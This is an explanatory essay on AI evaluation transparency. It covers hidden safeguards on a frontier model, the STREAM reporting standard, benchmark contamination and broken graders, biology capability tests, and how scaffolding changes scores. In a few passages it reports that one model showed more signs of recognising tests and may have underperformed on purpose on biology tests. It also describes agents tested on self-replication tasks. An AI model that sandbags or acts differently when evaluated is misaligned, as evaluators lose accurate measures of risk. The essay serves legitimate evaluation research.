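In June 2026, Anthropic made it unusually hard for outsiders to know whether safeguards had affected a result. When Fable 5 detected a risky request about biology or cybersecurity, it told the user and passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But for requests about building leading language models, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly changing its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the system card's original passage on this policy in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

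Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, but it didn't disclose when it applied the policy to a particular answer. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, complained that outside testers couldn't tell whether the model had failed or a safeguard had blocked it. The problem was worst for tests of AI research ability. If Fable 5 gave poor advice about a pretraining pipeline, a tester might conclude that the underlying model was bad at this work, when in fact Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answer. The tester would then underestimate one of the capabilities that people most want to monitor.

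Many others objected, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thought that "secret sabotage" lent weight to the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while denying it to others, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Making the safeguards visible would not address his objection.

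Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release, telling Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In an explanation reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

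The explanation is plausible, because someone trying to get around a filter learns something each time it visibly blocks a request. But the secrecy protected the safeguard by casting doubt on every poor answer on the subject, since the safeguard might have weakened it. Telling a few trusted evaluators which answers had been weakened would have corrected their results, but no one else's.

Testers still had trouble with the visible safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Neither score measures the underlying model, because the first includes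 answers by Opus 4.8 and the second depends heavily on how often the filter mistook a science question for a dangerous one.

On Vals AI's overall index, the same rule change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

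### The STREAM standard

STREAM would have required a report to disclose most of these conditions. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
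| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker and attack that the test concerns |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and who checked it |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | 3 | Confidence intervals and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test, and their qualifications |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

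The last group also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. These details could reveal a rushed decision, which scores alone would not show.

Under the standard, a report earns 1 point for fully satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for meeting a defined minimum, and 0 otherwise. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods. Full credit also requires an explanation of how the evaluators designed the prompts, with examples if possible, the limits on time or tokens, and a description of any data used for fine-tuning. The information has to appear in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline reported only in the benchmark's original paper.

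The score measures only the quality of reporting. A company could get full marks for carefully describing a bad test, or results that show its model is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

Developers can redact hazardous details without losing points under the standard. In a sample question about modifying a pathogen, the standard blacks out the pathogen's name, the trait to enhance and the laboratory steps. It leaves the structure of the task, the approximate length of the missing passages and a note that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader can see that the test demands a long, expert protocol without being able to follow it.

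If redaction would remove too much, the developer can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. It can do the same with methods of defeating safeguards and sensitive elicitation methods. This protects commercial secrets as well as public safety, and readers may not be able to tell why the developer withheld the details. They also have to trust that the outside body saw everything relevant.

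### How three companies' reports compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the companies published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They then sent their judgements to the companies for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, so the study tests the reports against the researchers' own idea of good practice.

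The count is out of 23 criteria, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives. For example, a test graded by people doesn't need the criteria for automated grading. Of the 23, 16 were at least partly met by at least one company on at least one benchmark, but only eight were fully met. No single benchmark came close to combining the best practices. The best-reported benchmark for o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

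Some omissions changed what the results seemed to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for experts, the model outscored them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

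The format of that test also hid progress at OpenAI. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that requires finding every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. A policymaker who read only OpenAI's figures might have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

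The companies all failed to meet seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic's report, for instance, included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge, but readers couldn't tell whether it required reasoning or only recall. With so few questions, the score was also imprecise. By the formula above, a score of about 71% could reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 86%.

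Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have withheld questions and elicitation methods because of security, contamination or commercial value. Those reasons don't easily explain why human baselines or the number of questions were missing, since the companies could often have copied them from a published paper. The study covered only three reports, all from companies that already disclosed more than most.

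### Model reports in 2026

The reports have since grown longer, but their conclusions remain hard to compare. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, met the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity and its High thresholds in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement. Google reported only that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's first levels of concern for cyberattacks and biological information, or a further level for evading human oversight. Each company defines its own thresholds, and Google's wording may reflect a weaker model or just a more cautious developer.

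Mowshowitz welcomed Google's 217-page safety report on Argon, which accompanied a 14-page model card, but often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant. He also objected that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever made Argon look better. Google could have made consistent comparisons without compromising security.

Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for acknowledging that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement, and for plainly reporting that its new models had become easier to trick into breaking their rules. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. The model's scores on some biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that it may have underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's disclosure gives readers more reason to question those scores.

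Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names its cyber tests and links to a redacted risk report. In the report, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. Outsiders can examine a verdict more closely when they know which tests it rests on. For example, MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision about chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic had apparently introduced its newest automated test for the novel-weapons threshold in May, with Opus 4.8.

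Most Chinese developers publish far less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express (2026), SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had such results by launch. The firm counted tests of harmful output, privacy and refusals as well as dangerous capabilities, but not general claims that a company had tested a model. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models.

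The companies may have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, which also don't publish a full report for every model. A count of all releases since 2021 also gives minor models the same weight as leading ones. Looking only at leading text models avoids that problem, and no major Chinese developer had released one with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. Several of these companies release open-weight models, so test results published after launch come too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

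## Test questions, tasks and grading methods

Readers need to know something about a test to understand what its scores mean. A test has questions or tasks, an answer key, and a rule for turning answers into a score. The scoring rule is usually safe to publish and can explain, for example, why o3 got two different scores in virology. The questions and answers are harder to publish safely.

### How a published test can do harm

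Some tests contain dangerous knowledge. If a question describes a failed experiment with a virus and the answer key explains how to fix it, anyone with the key can learn the fix without using a model. Even without its answer, the question can be an attention hazard, meaning that it draws attention to a dangerous idea.

Publishing a harmless test can still ruin it, because later models may have seen the answers in training. This contamination is a particular problem in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a developer may add unnecessary safeguards in response to an inflated score, or dismiss a worrying score as contamination when the ability is real.

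Developers can also train towards a published test, even if they never use its questions. A competitor of the sourdough company could read the 200 cases, pay bakers to write 5,000 similar ones, and fine-tune a model on them. The model's score would probably rise much more than its general knowledge of baking. If the subject were virology, the training might create the ability that evaluators were worried about. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could instead train its model to fail this kind of question while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

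### What outsiders lose when a test is secret

In 2024 most tests of whether AI models could help build weapons were private. Li, Pan and colleagues argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that this held back research on measuring and reducing misuse. They released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of several thousand questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose the baking company's answer key gives the wrong fault for 20 of its 200 loaves. A model that diagnoses every loaf correctly will score 90%, and outside bakers can't correct the key because they can't see the cases. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* mentions a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. Either the models or the key may be wrong, but a virologist who can't see the questions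 can't help to settle it. Other researchers also can't repeat a secret test on a new model or check that the evaluator ran it properly.

### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination involves SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model has to change the code of open-source software, usually to fix a bug, and small programs test whether the change works. Each task began as a real issue that programmers had already resolved on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI chose the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had reviewed each candidate. Developers then widely used the scores to advertise new models.

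By February 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two investigations into the reason.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had 15 turns to find out what each model had memorized. Another model rated how much task-specific information came out, and for the worst cases a further judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task for some tasks. Gemini did both for one task when given only the task's ID, and Claude reproduced a comment in the code word for word.

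In the other investigation, engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the grading programs required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the task description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

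The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, but that is still about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them honestly, the maximum honest score would be about 84%. The 80.9% that looked like a plateau may therefore have been close to that maximum.

Flawed grading makes contamination worse, because a model that has seen the answer can pass a test that would reject a valid solution written without that knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting with a specific name that the task description didn't give, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a particular version of the software.

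OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score, and a model that remembered some tasks may not have remembered most of them. But OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to stop reporting scores on the benchmark and to recommend that other developers do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Keeping the list of 500 tasks secret would not have prevented this, because the bugs and their fixes were already public. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same method found less contamination and no complete fix reproduced word for word. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. These audits are a warning about openness, but also a good argument for it, because reviewers could find the faults only by having the tasks and the grading programs.

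### Ways to reduce the harm

Evaluators have several remedies, but each protects against only some of the harms.

Proxy questions are close to a hazard without being hazardous themselves, so they limit the spread of dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. A precursor is something people usually have to learn first, a neighbour is something less sensitive on the same topic, and a component is one of several parts an attacker would need. If the sourdough company wanted to know whether a model had learned its secret recipe, it could publish questions about how temperature affects dough. A model that failed them would be unlikely to know the recipe, but passing them would not show that it did.

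Proxy questions are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning needed to combine what it knows into a weapon. Once most models score highly, the test loses its main use because it can no longer rule anything out. Proxy questions are also as easy to memorise or train towards as any other questions.

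Expert screening catches dangerous content that the question writers overlooked. For WMDP, experts flagged any question they thought sensitive, and the team removed it. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers assessed whether publication would comply with US export controls. Reviewers who judge questions one at a time may still miss a danger in the whole collection, since thousands of individually harmless questions can together show a reader what to study.

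A private held-out set is a group of questions the evaluator never publishes. It protects against all three harms while it stays private, and it can also be used to check a public test. Li and colleagues kept private 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to release. They then tried "unlearning" (training a model to lose particular knowledge) on two models. Accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% for Zephyr-7B and from 76.3% to 30.9% for Yi-34B. Guessing would give 25%.

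Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions tracked more dangerous knowledge, as proxies should, and that the models hadn't just learned to fail the published questions. The evidence comes from only two models, though, and the unlearning method also removed much of their knowledge of introductory virology.

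A held-out set can also reveal contamination. Suppose the sourdough company publishes 100 of its cases, chosen at random, and keeps the other 100. A year later, a new model gets 90% of the public cases right and 71% of the private ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is approximately

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of cases. This gives a gap of 19 points, plus or minus 11, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the developer had instead trained on 5,000 imitations, both scores might have risen together and the company would have seen no gap. A held-out set catches memorised answers more reliably than it catches training towards a style of question.

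Testing a model on private questions can expose them to its developer, because the evaluator has to send them to the model, which often runs on the developer's own servers. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Claude Fable 5 for this reason.

Evaluators who keep most of a test private can still publish a redacted sample question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends one example from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for a sample in their standard. A sample lets outsiders judge whether the test requires reasoning or only recall, and if it leaks into training data, the evaluator loses only one question. But an evaluator can pick its best question, and readers cannot tell whether the others are as good.

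A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the evaluator puts in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Evaluators can also ask a finished model to complete the string, and if it can, it has probably seen the files. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for canary strings and that people who post tests online protect them with passwords. Both measures take little effort, but they only help prevent developers from training on a test by accident. The string doesn't help if someone copies a question without it or if a developer doesn't filter for it, and it doesn't stop a person who wants dangerous knowledge from reading the question.

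The last option is to publish a test's design without its questions. The evaluator describes who wrote the questions, how other experts checked them, how grading works and how well people did. Other researchers can criticise the method, or use it to write their own questions and see whether they get similar results, but they can't check the original answer key for errors. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of models' safeguards, reports an overall grade for each system and category results pooled across systems, but only authorised auditors and researchers can see the test items.

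### Two biology tests

WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are well-known tests of biological knowledge that differ in who can see the questions. Li and colleagues filtered WMDP and then released it publicly. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, published VCT's design and results in 2025 but shares the questions only with selected parties.

| | WMDP | VCT |
|---|---|---|
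| Size | 4,157 questions in the first version of the paper, including 1,520 on biology | 322 questions, including 221 with an image |
| Subject | Knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Practical problems in virology laboratories |
| Format | One correct choice out of four | Select every correct statement and no incorrect ones |
| Access | Public | Selected developers and evaluators |
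| Expert comparison | Several models at or above expert level by 2025 | Experts averaged 22.1% |
| Early scores | 65.5% and 76.3% on biology (Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B) | 43.8% (o3) |
| Scores in 2026 | Close to the maximum | 52.0% (GPT-5.5, April) |

The formats explain part of the difference in scores. A model that guesses on WMDP gets about 25%. On VCT it has to judge every statement correctly, so its chance of guessing a question with *k* statements correctly is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about 6% with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

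WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge, while each VCT question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and other experts reviewed each one without knowing who wrote it. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also excluded a small amount of material as too hazardous, so VCT relies on screening as well as secrecy.

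The experts averaged 22.1%, which is surprisingly low, especially since each virologist answered only questions in their own area of expertise. SecureBio attributes this to how the answers were set: each is the consensus of a few virologists, and individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected. A sceptic might suspect that the answers are wrong, and would need to see the questions to check.

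Models have improved quickly on both tests. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) evaluated 27 models released up to April 2025. Several matched or exceeded experts on WMDP's biology questions, and o3 scored twice as high as experts on the text-only part of VCT. By April 2026, a report quoted in the blog post *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (Intelligibberish, 2026) described WMDP as "largely saturated", meaning that leading models scored too close to perfect for the test to distinguish between them. The post gives no exact score.

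VCT has lasted longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert, and o3 beat 94% of experts a year later. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased version of GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and any expert who had taken the test.

Secrecy explains at most part of this difference. Zephyr-7B, a small model that existed before Li and colleagues published WMDP, can't have learned the answers from their release, yet it got almost two-thirds of the biology questions right. WMDP was too easy to stay useful for long, even if nobody had trained on it. Contamination may have raised later scores. The public results can't show by how much, but testing current models on the 122 private questions could.

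In July 2026 SecureBio released a new version of VCT with 279 questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions without images. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, Reflection AI's model, Beam, scored 52%, and experts scored 21.1%. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0%, which came from the older version with images. But they show that models anyone can download now do much better than experts on this kind of question.

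Reflection AI also ran SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work on viruses that could be used as weapons. All 13 models beat the expert reference of 31%, and Beam scored highest, at 61%. Results on the less sensitive test therefore correctly pointed to high scores on the more sensitive one, although the models ranked differently. This supports the use of proxy questions, which are helpful because models often refuse to discuss the hazard itself. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions about dangerous pathogens, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%.

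SecureBio's arrangement depends on trusting the developers who have the questions. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's statement that major laboratories share VCT through the Frontier Model Forum. This keeps the answers away from the public and reduces accidental contamination, but a developer could still train on the questions, or on thousands of similar ones it writes itself. There is no public evidence that any developer has done so. SecureBio now publishes all its scores on a public dashboard, so outsiders can follow the trend, but they would find it hard to tell whether a higher score came from a more capable model or from training for the test.

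## Scaffolding and other ways of drawing out capability

An evaluator can also raise a model's score without training it on anything. The sourdough model's score, for example, rose from 48% to 71% with a scaffold, while its weights stayed the same. (Fine-tuning is a form of elicitation too, but it does change the weights.)

Elicitation is part of both evaluation and capability research. If the company had tested its model only without the scaffold, it would have wrongly concluded that the model fell well short of a professional baker. The scaffold corrects the measurement and improves the company's product. If the company publishes the code so that others can check the 71%, anyone with a similar model can make the same improvement.

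### How a fixed model can do better

Changing the prompt is the easiest method. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a small, general prompt change, which it calls "stop-and-report", on an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports higher average scores in all four set-ups of ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze test, but little difference on command-line tasks. The change also made the runs more expensive, and it is unclear whether scores rose because the model used its information better or simply because it did more thinking.

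Another method is to let the model try again. If it solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. This is only useful to someone who can recognise a success. A hacker usually can, because the break-in either works or doesn't. The sourdough scaffold takes a vote because a novice baker can't tell which of ten conflicting diagnoses is right. If there are two plausible diagnoses and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote among five drafts is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time.

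Tools can do work that a model does badly, such as arithmetic. Memory matters on long tasks because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a task outgrows that limit, the scaffold has to drop the oldest part or have the model summarise it (compaction).

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured several of these effects together in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave models far more tokens than usual, used compaction, and let them submit up to 999 answers to a task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 12 points on average. On SWE-bench Pro, where evaluators already allow about 16 million tokens, raising it to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were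 still improving at 50 million tokens, so the experiment didn't find their limit.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. The 9-point figure overstates the benefit to a user, because a task counted as solved if any of the answers was correct, and a user wouldn't know which one to believe. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and describe the results as a lower bound.

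These methods partly reveal what was already in the model, but they can also add to what it can do. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model may be able to carry out every step of a scaffold's procedure and still be unable to do the whole procedure by itself, much as a person who can multiply single digits may need paper to multiply long numbers. In experiments with nested brackets and a maze-like puzzle, small models trained to imitate the complete procedure fell short of it, even with more training data.

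Other scaffolds mostly make a model more dependable. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared optimised scaffolds with alternatives such as a larger model or more computation. It found that a scaffold could improve results overall but worsen them on hard tasks. A scaffold that beat the alternatives on the first attempt could also fall behind them once every system had many attempts. Such a scaffold is of little help to an attacker who can try a hundred times and check each result, but helps someone with a single chance more.

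### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which is scored by comparing the number of actions a model needs to solve games with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's context management.

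The standard harness is deliberately plain and the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and compacts long conversations. The difference was large at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
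|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

Astra did far better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run also cost less ($23,457 against $26,098), because Astra didn't have to work out each game again at every move.

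OpenAI had found the same effect in July. Its staff were puzzled by their models' low scores on the test, then discovered that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that enabling retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

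OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because it trains and sells its models with them. The foundation replies that the plain harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI ought to manage with its own notes. Both arguments are reasonable, but the higher score is more useful for judging risk, since any paying customer can turn the settings on.

Readers who don't know which harness produced a score can badly misjudge progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from a new harness, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard one. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but the new harness accounted for the remaining 37 points.

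Scaffolds don't always matter this much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that switching harnesses changed a model's success rate on programming tasks by at most 8 points, although the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. Older models seem to have depended more on their scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

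One possible explanation is that developers now train models inside coding agents, so the models learn to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop without a scaffold's help. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. It would also fit the ARC-AGI-3 results, because OpenAI's models had learned to rely on their earlier reasoning, which the standard harness removed. The adapter helped mainly by restoring access to that reasoning.

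### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 23 points in bread diagnosis and one of 37 points in puzzle games are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches a certain score with the help of some method. Let *C*′ be the computation needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the method. Then

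compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

Both models should make the best use of their training budgets, or the ratio will partly reflect waste.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. If *C* is 1 unit, GPT-3 used 20 units and still scored lower, so *C*′ and the gain must both be more than 20. On general question answering, Toolformer beat a different model trained with only 7 times as much computation, so the evidence there supports a gain of just over 7.

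Some of the other estimates are:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning the model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent that plans and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
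| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

These figures come from other people's published results, and Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in any single one. The unit is also hard to interpret when extra pretraining barely helps. The estimate for training a model to follow instructions is over 3,900, mostly because larger base models are still bad at following instructions. And a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the computation.

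Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same unit to newer models in August 2025. Epoch fitted a curve relating the training computation of OpenAI's models to their scores, and estimated from it that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training computation to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Estimates for Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value around 10.

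Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which is training, not elicitation. For the Claude models, Epoch attributed roughly equal parts of the gain to this training and to longer thinking, which would make each worth a factor of about three. The estimate rests on few data points and on guesses about which older model each reasoning model was based on.

Elicitation methods are hard to govern because they cost so little compared with training. Davidson and colleagues put the computation for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organisations could afford. The cheapest enhancements that involve fine-tuning cost less than 0.01% of pretraining, or under $5,000 for a model of that size, and a better prompt costs nothing to develop except labour. Many more people can therefore raise a model's capabilities above the level its developer tested. Davidson and colleagues suggest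 that developers leave a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability they consider dangerous. Each time someone publishes a better elicitation method, models already in use move closer to that level.

### Whether to publish the method

Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted in 2025 about biological evaluations thought that developers should disclose their elicitation methods publicly. There wasn't enough consensus, though, and the Forum recommended sharing the details only within trusted networks. It accepted that readers need these details to interpret a result and that other evaluators need them to reproduce it, but it worried that publication would draw malicious users' attention to dangerous capabilities and help them misuse models.

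*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) distinguished testing for dangerous capabilities from eliciting more of them, and applied its warning about sharing to the methods for eliciting more. In practice the two are hard to separate. For example, OpenAI's two settings corrected a test and also nearly tripled a score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* doesn't repeat the warning in the matching paragraph. Elsewhere it recommends that evaluation reports document their elicitation procedure, but it doesn't specify that the reports must be public.

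*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) adds to the case for caution. Strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker, cheaper ones, which then performed closer to the level of much stronger models. The strong model had to work out the structure of the task only once, and the weaker model could reuse the result. The tasks involved reasoning about what other people believe, so the same may not happen in virology. If it did, a published scaffold could transfer part of a closed model's skill to an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove.

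The argument for publishing is that a score means little without its method. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, says that a claim about capability that omits the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that outside evaluators could better interpret and validate a developer's own results if they knew how the developer had run its tests, including whether it had used a fine-tuned version of the model. That paper is about giving information to evaluators, though, so it supports private sharing at least as much as publication.

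The elicitation method matters more when a developer claims that its model can't do something dangerous than when it shows that the model can. A weak scaffold doesn't undermine a demonstrated capability, since a better one could only reveal more, but it could be the reason a model failed. Some of the Forum's experts therefore wanted more transparency for claims of inability. The methods behind those claims also seem safer to explain, because an attacker gains less from copying a method that failed. But the same method might work on a later model, so explaining it still carries some risk.

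### What ARC Evals withheld, and what METR publishes

ARC Evals faced this choice in 2023, when it built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks related to acquiring resources and making copies of themselves. The agents completed only the easiest ones. Christiano noted in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that the published account left out the transcripts, the agents' designs and any detailed discussion of their behaviour.

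The missing details were important because the result was reassuring, and without them readers couldn't tell whether the models lacked the necessary skills or the agents were badly built. But few people knew how to build good agents at the time, and a careful account of why these failed might have helped others improve theirs. Christiano was less worried about this than most, partly because of his argument about overhang.

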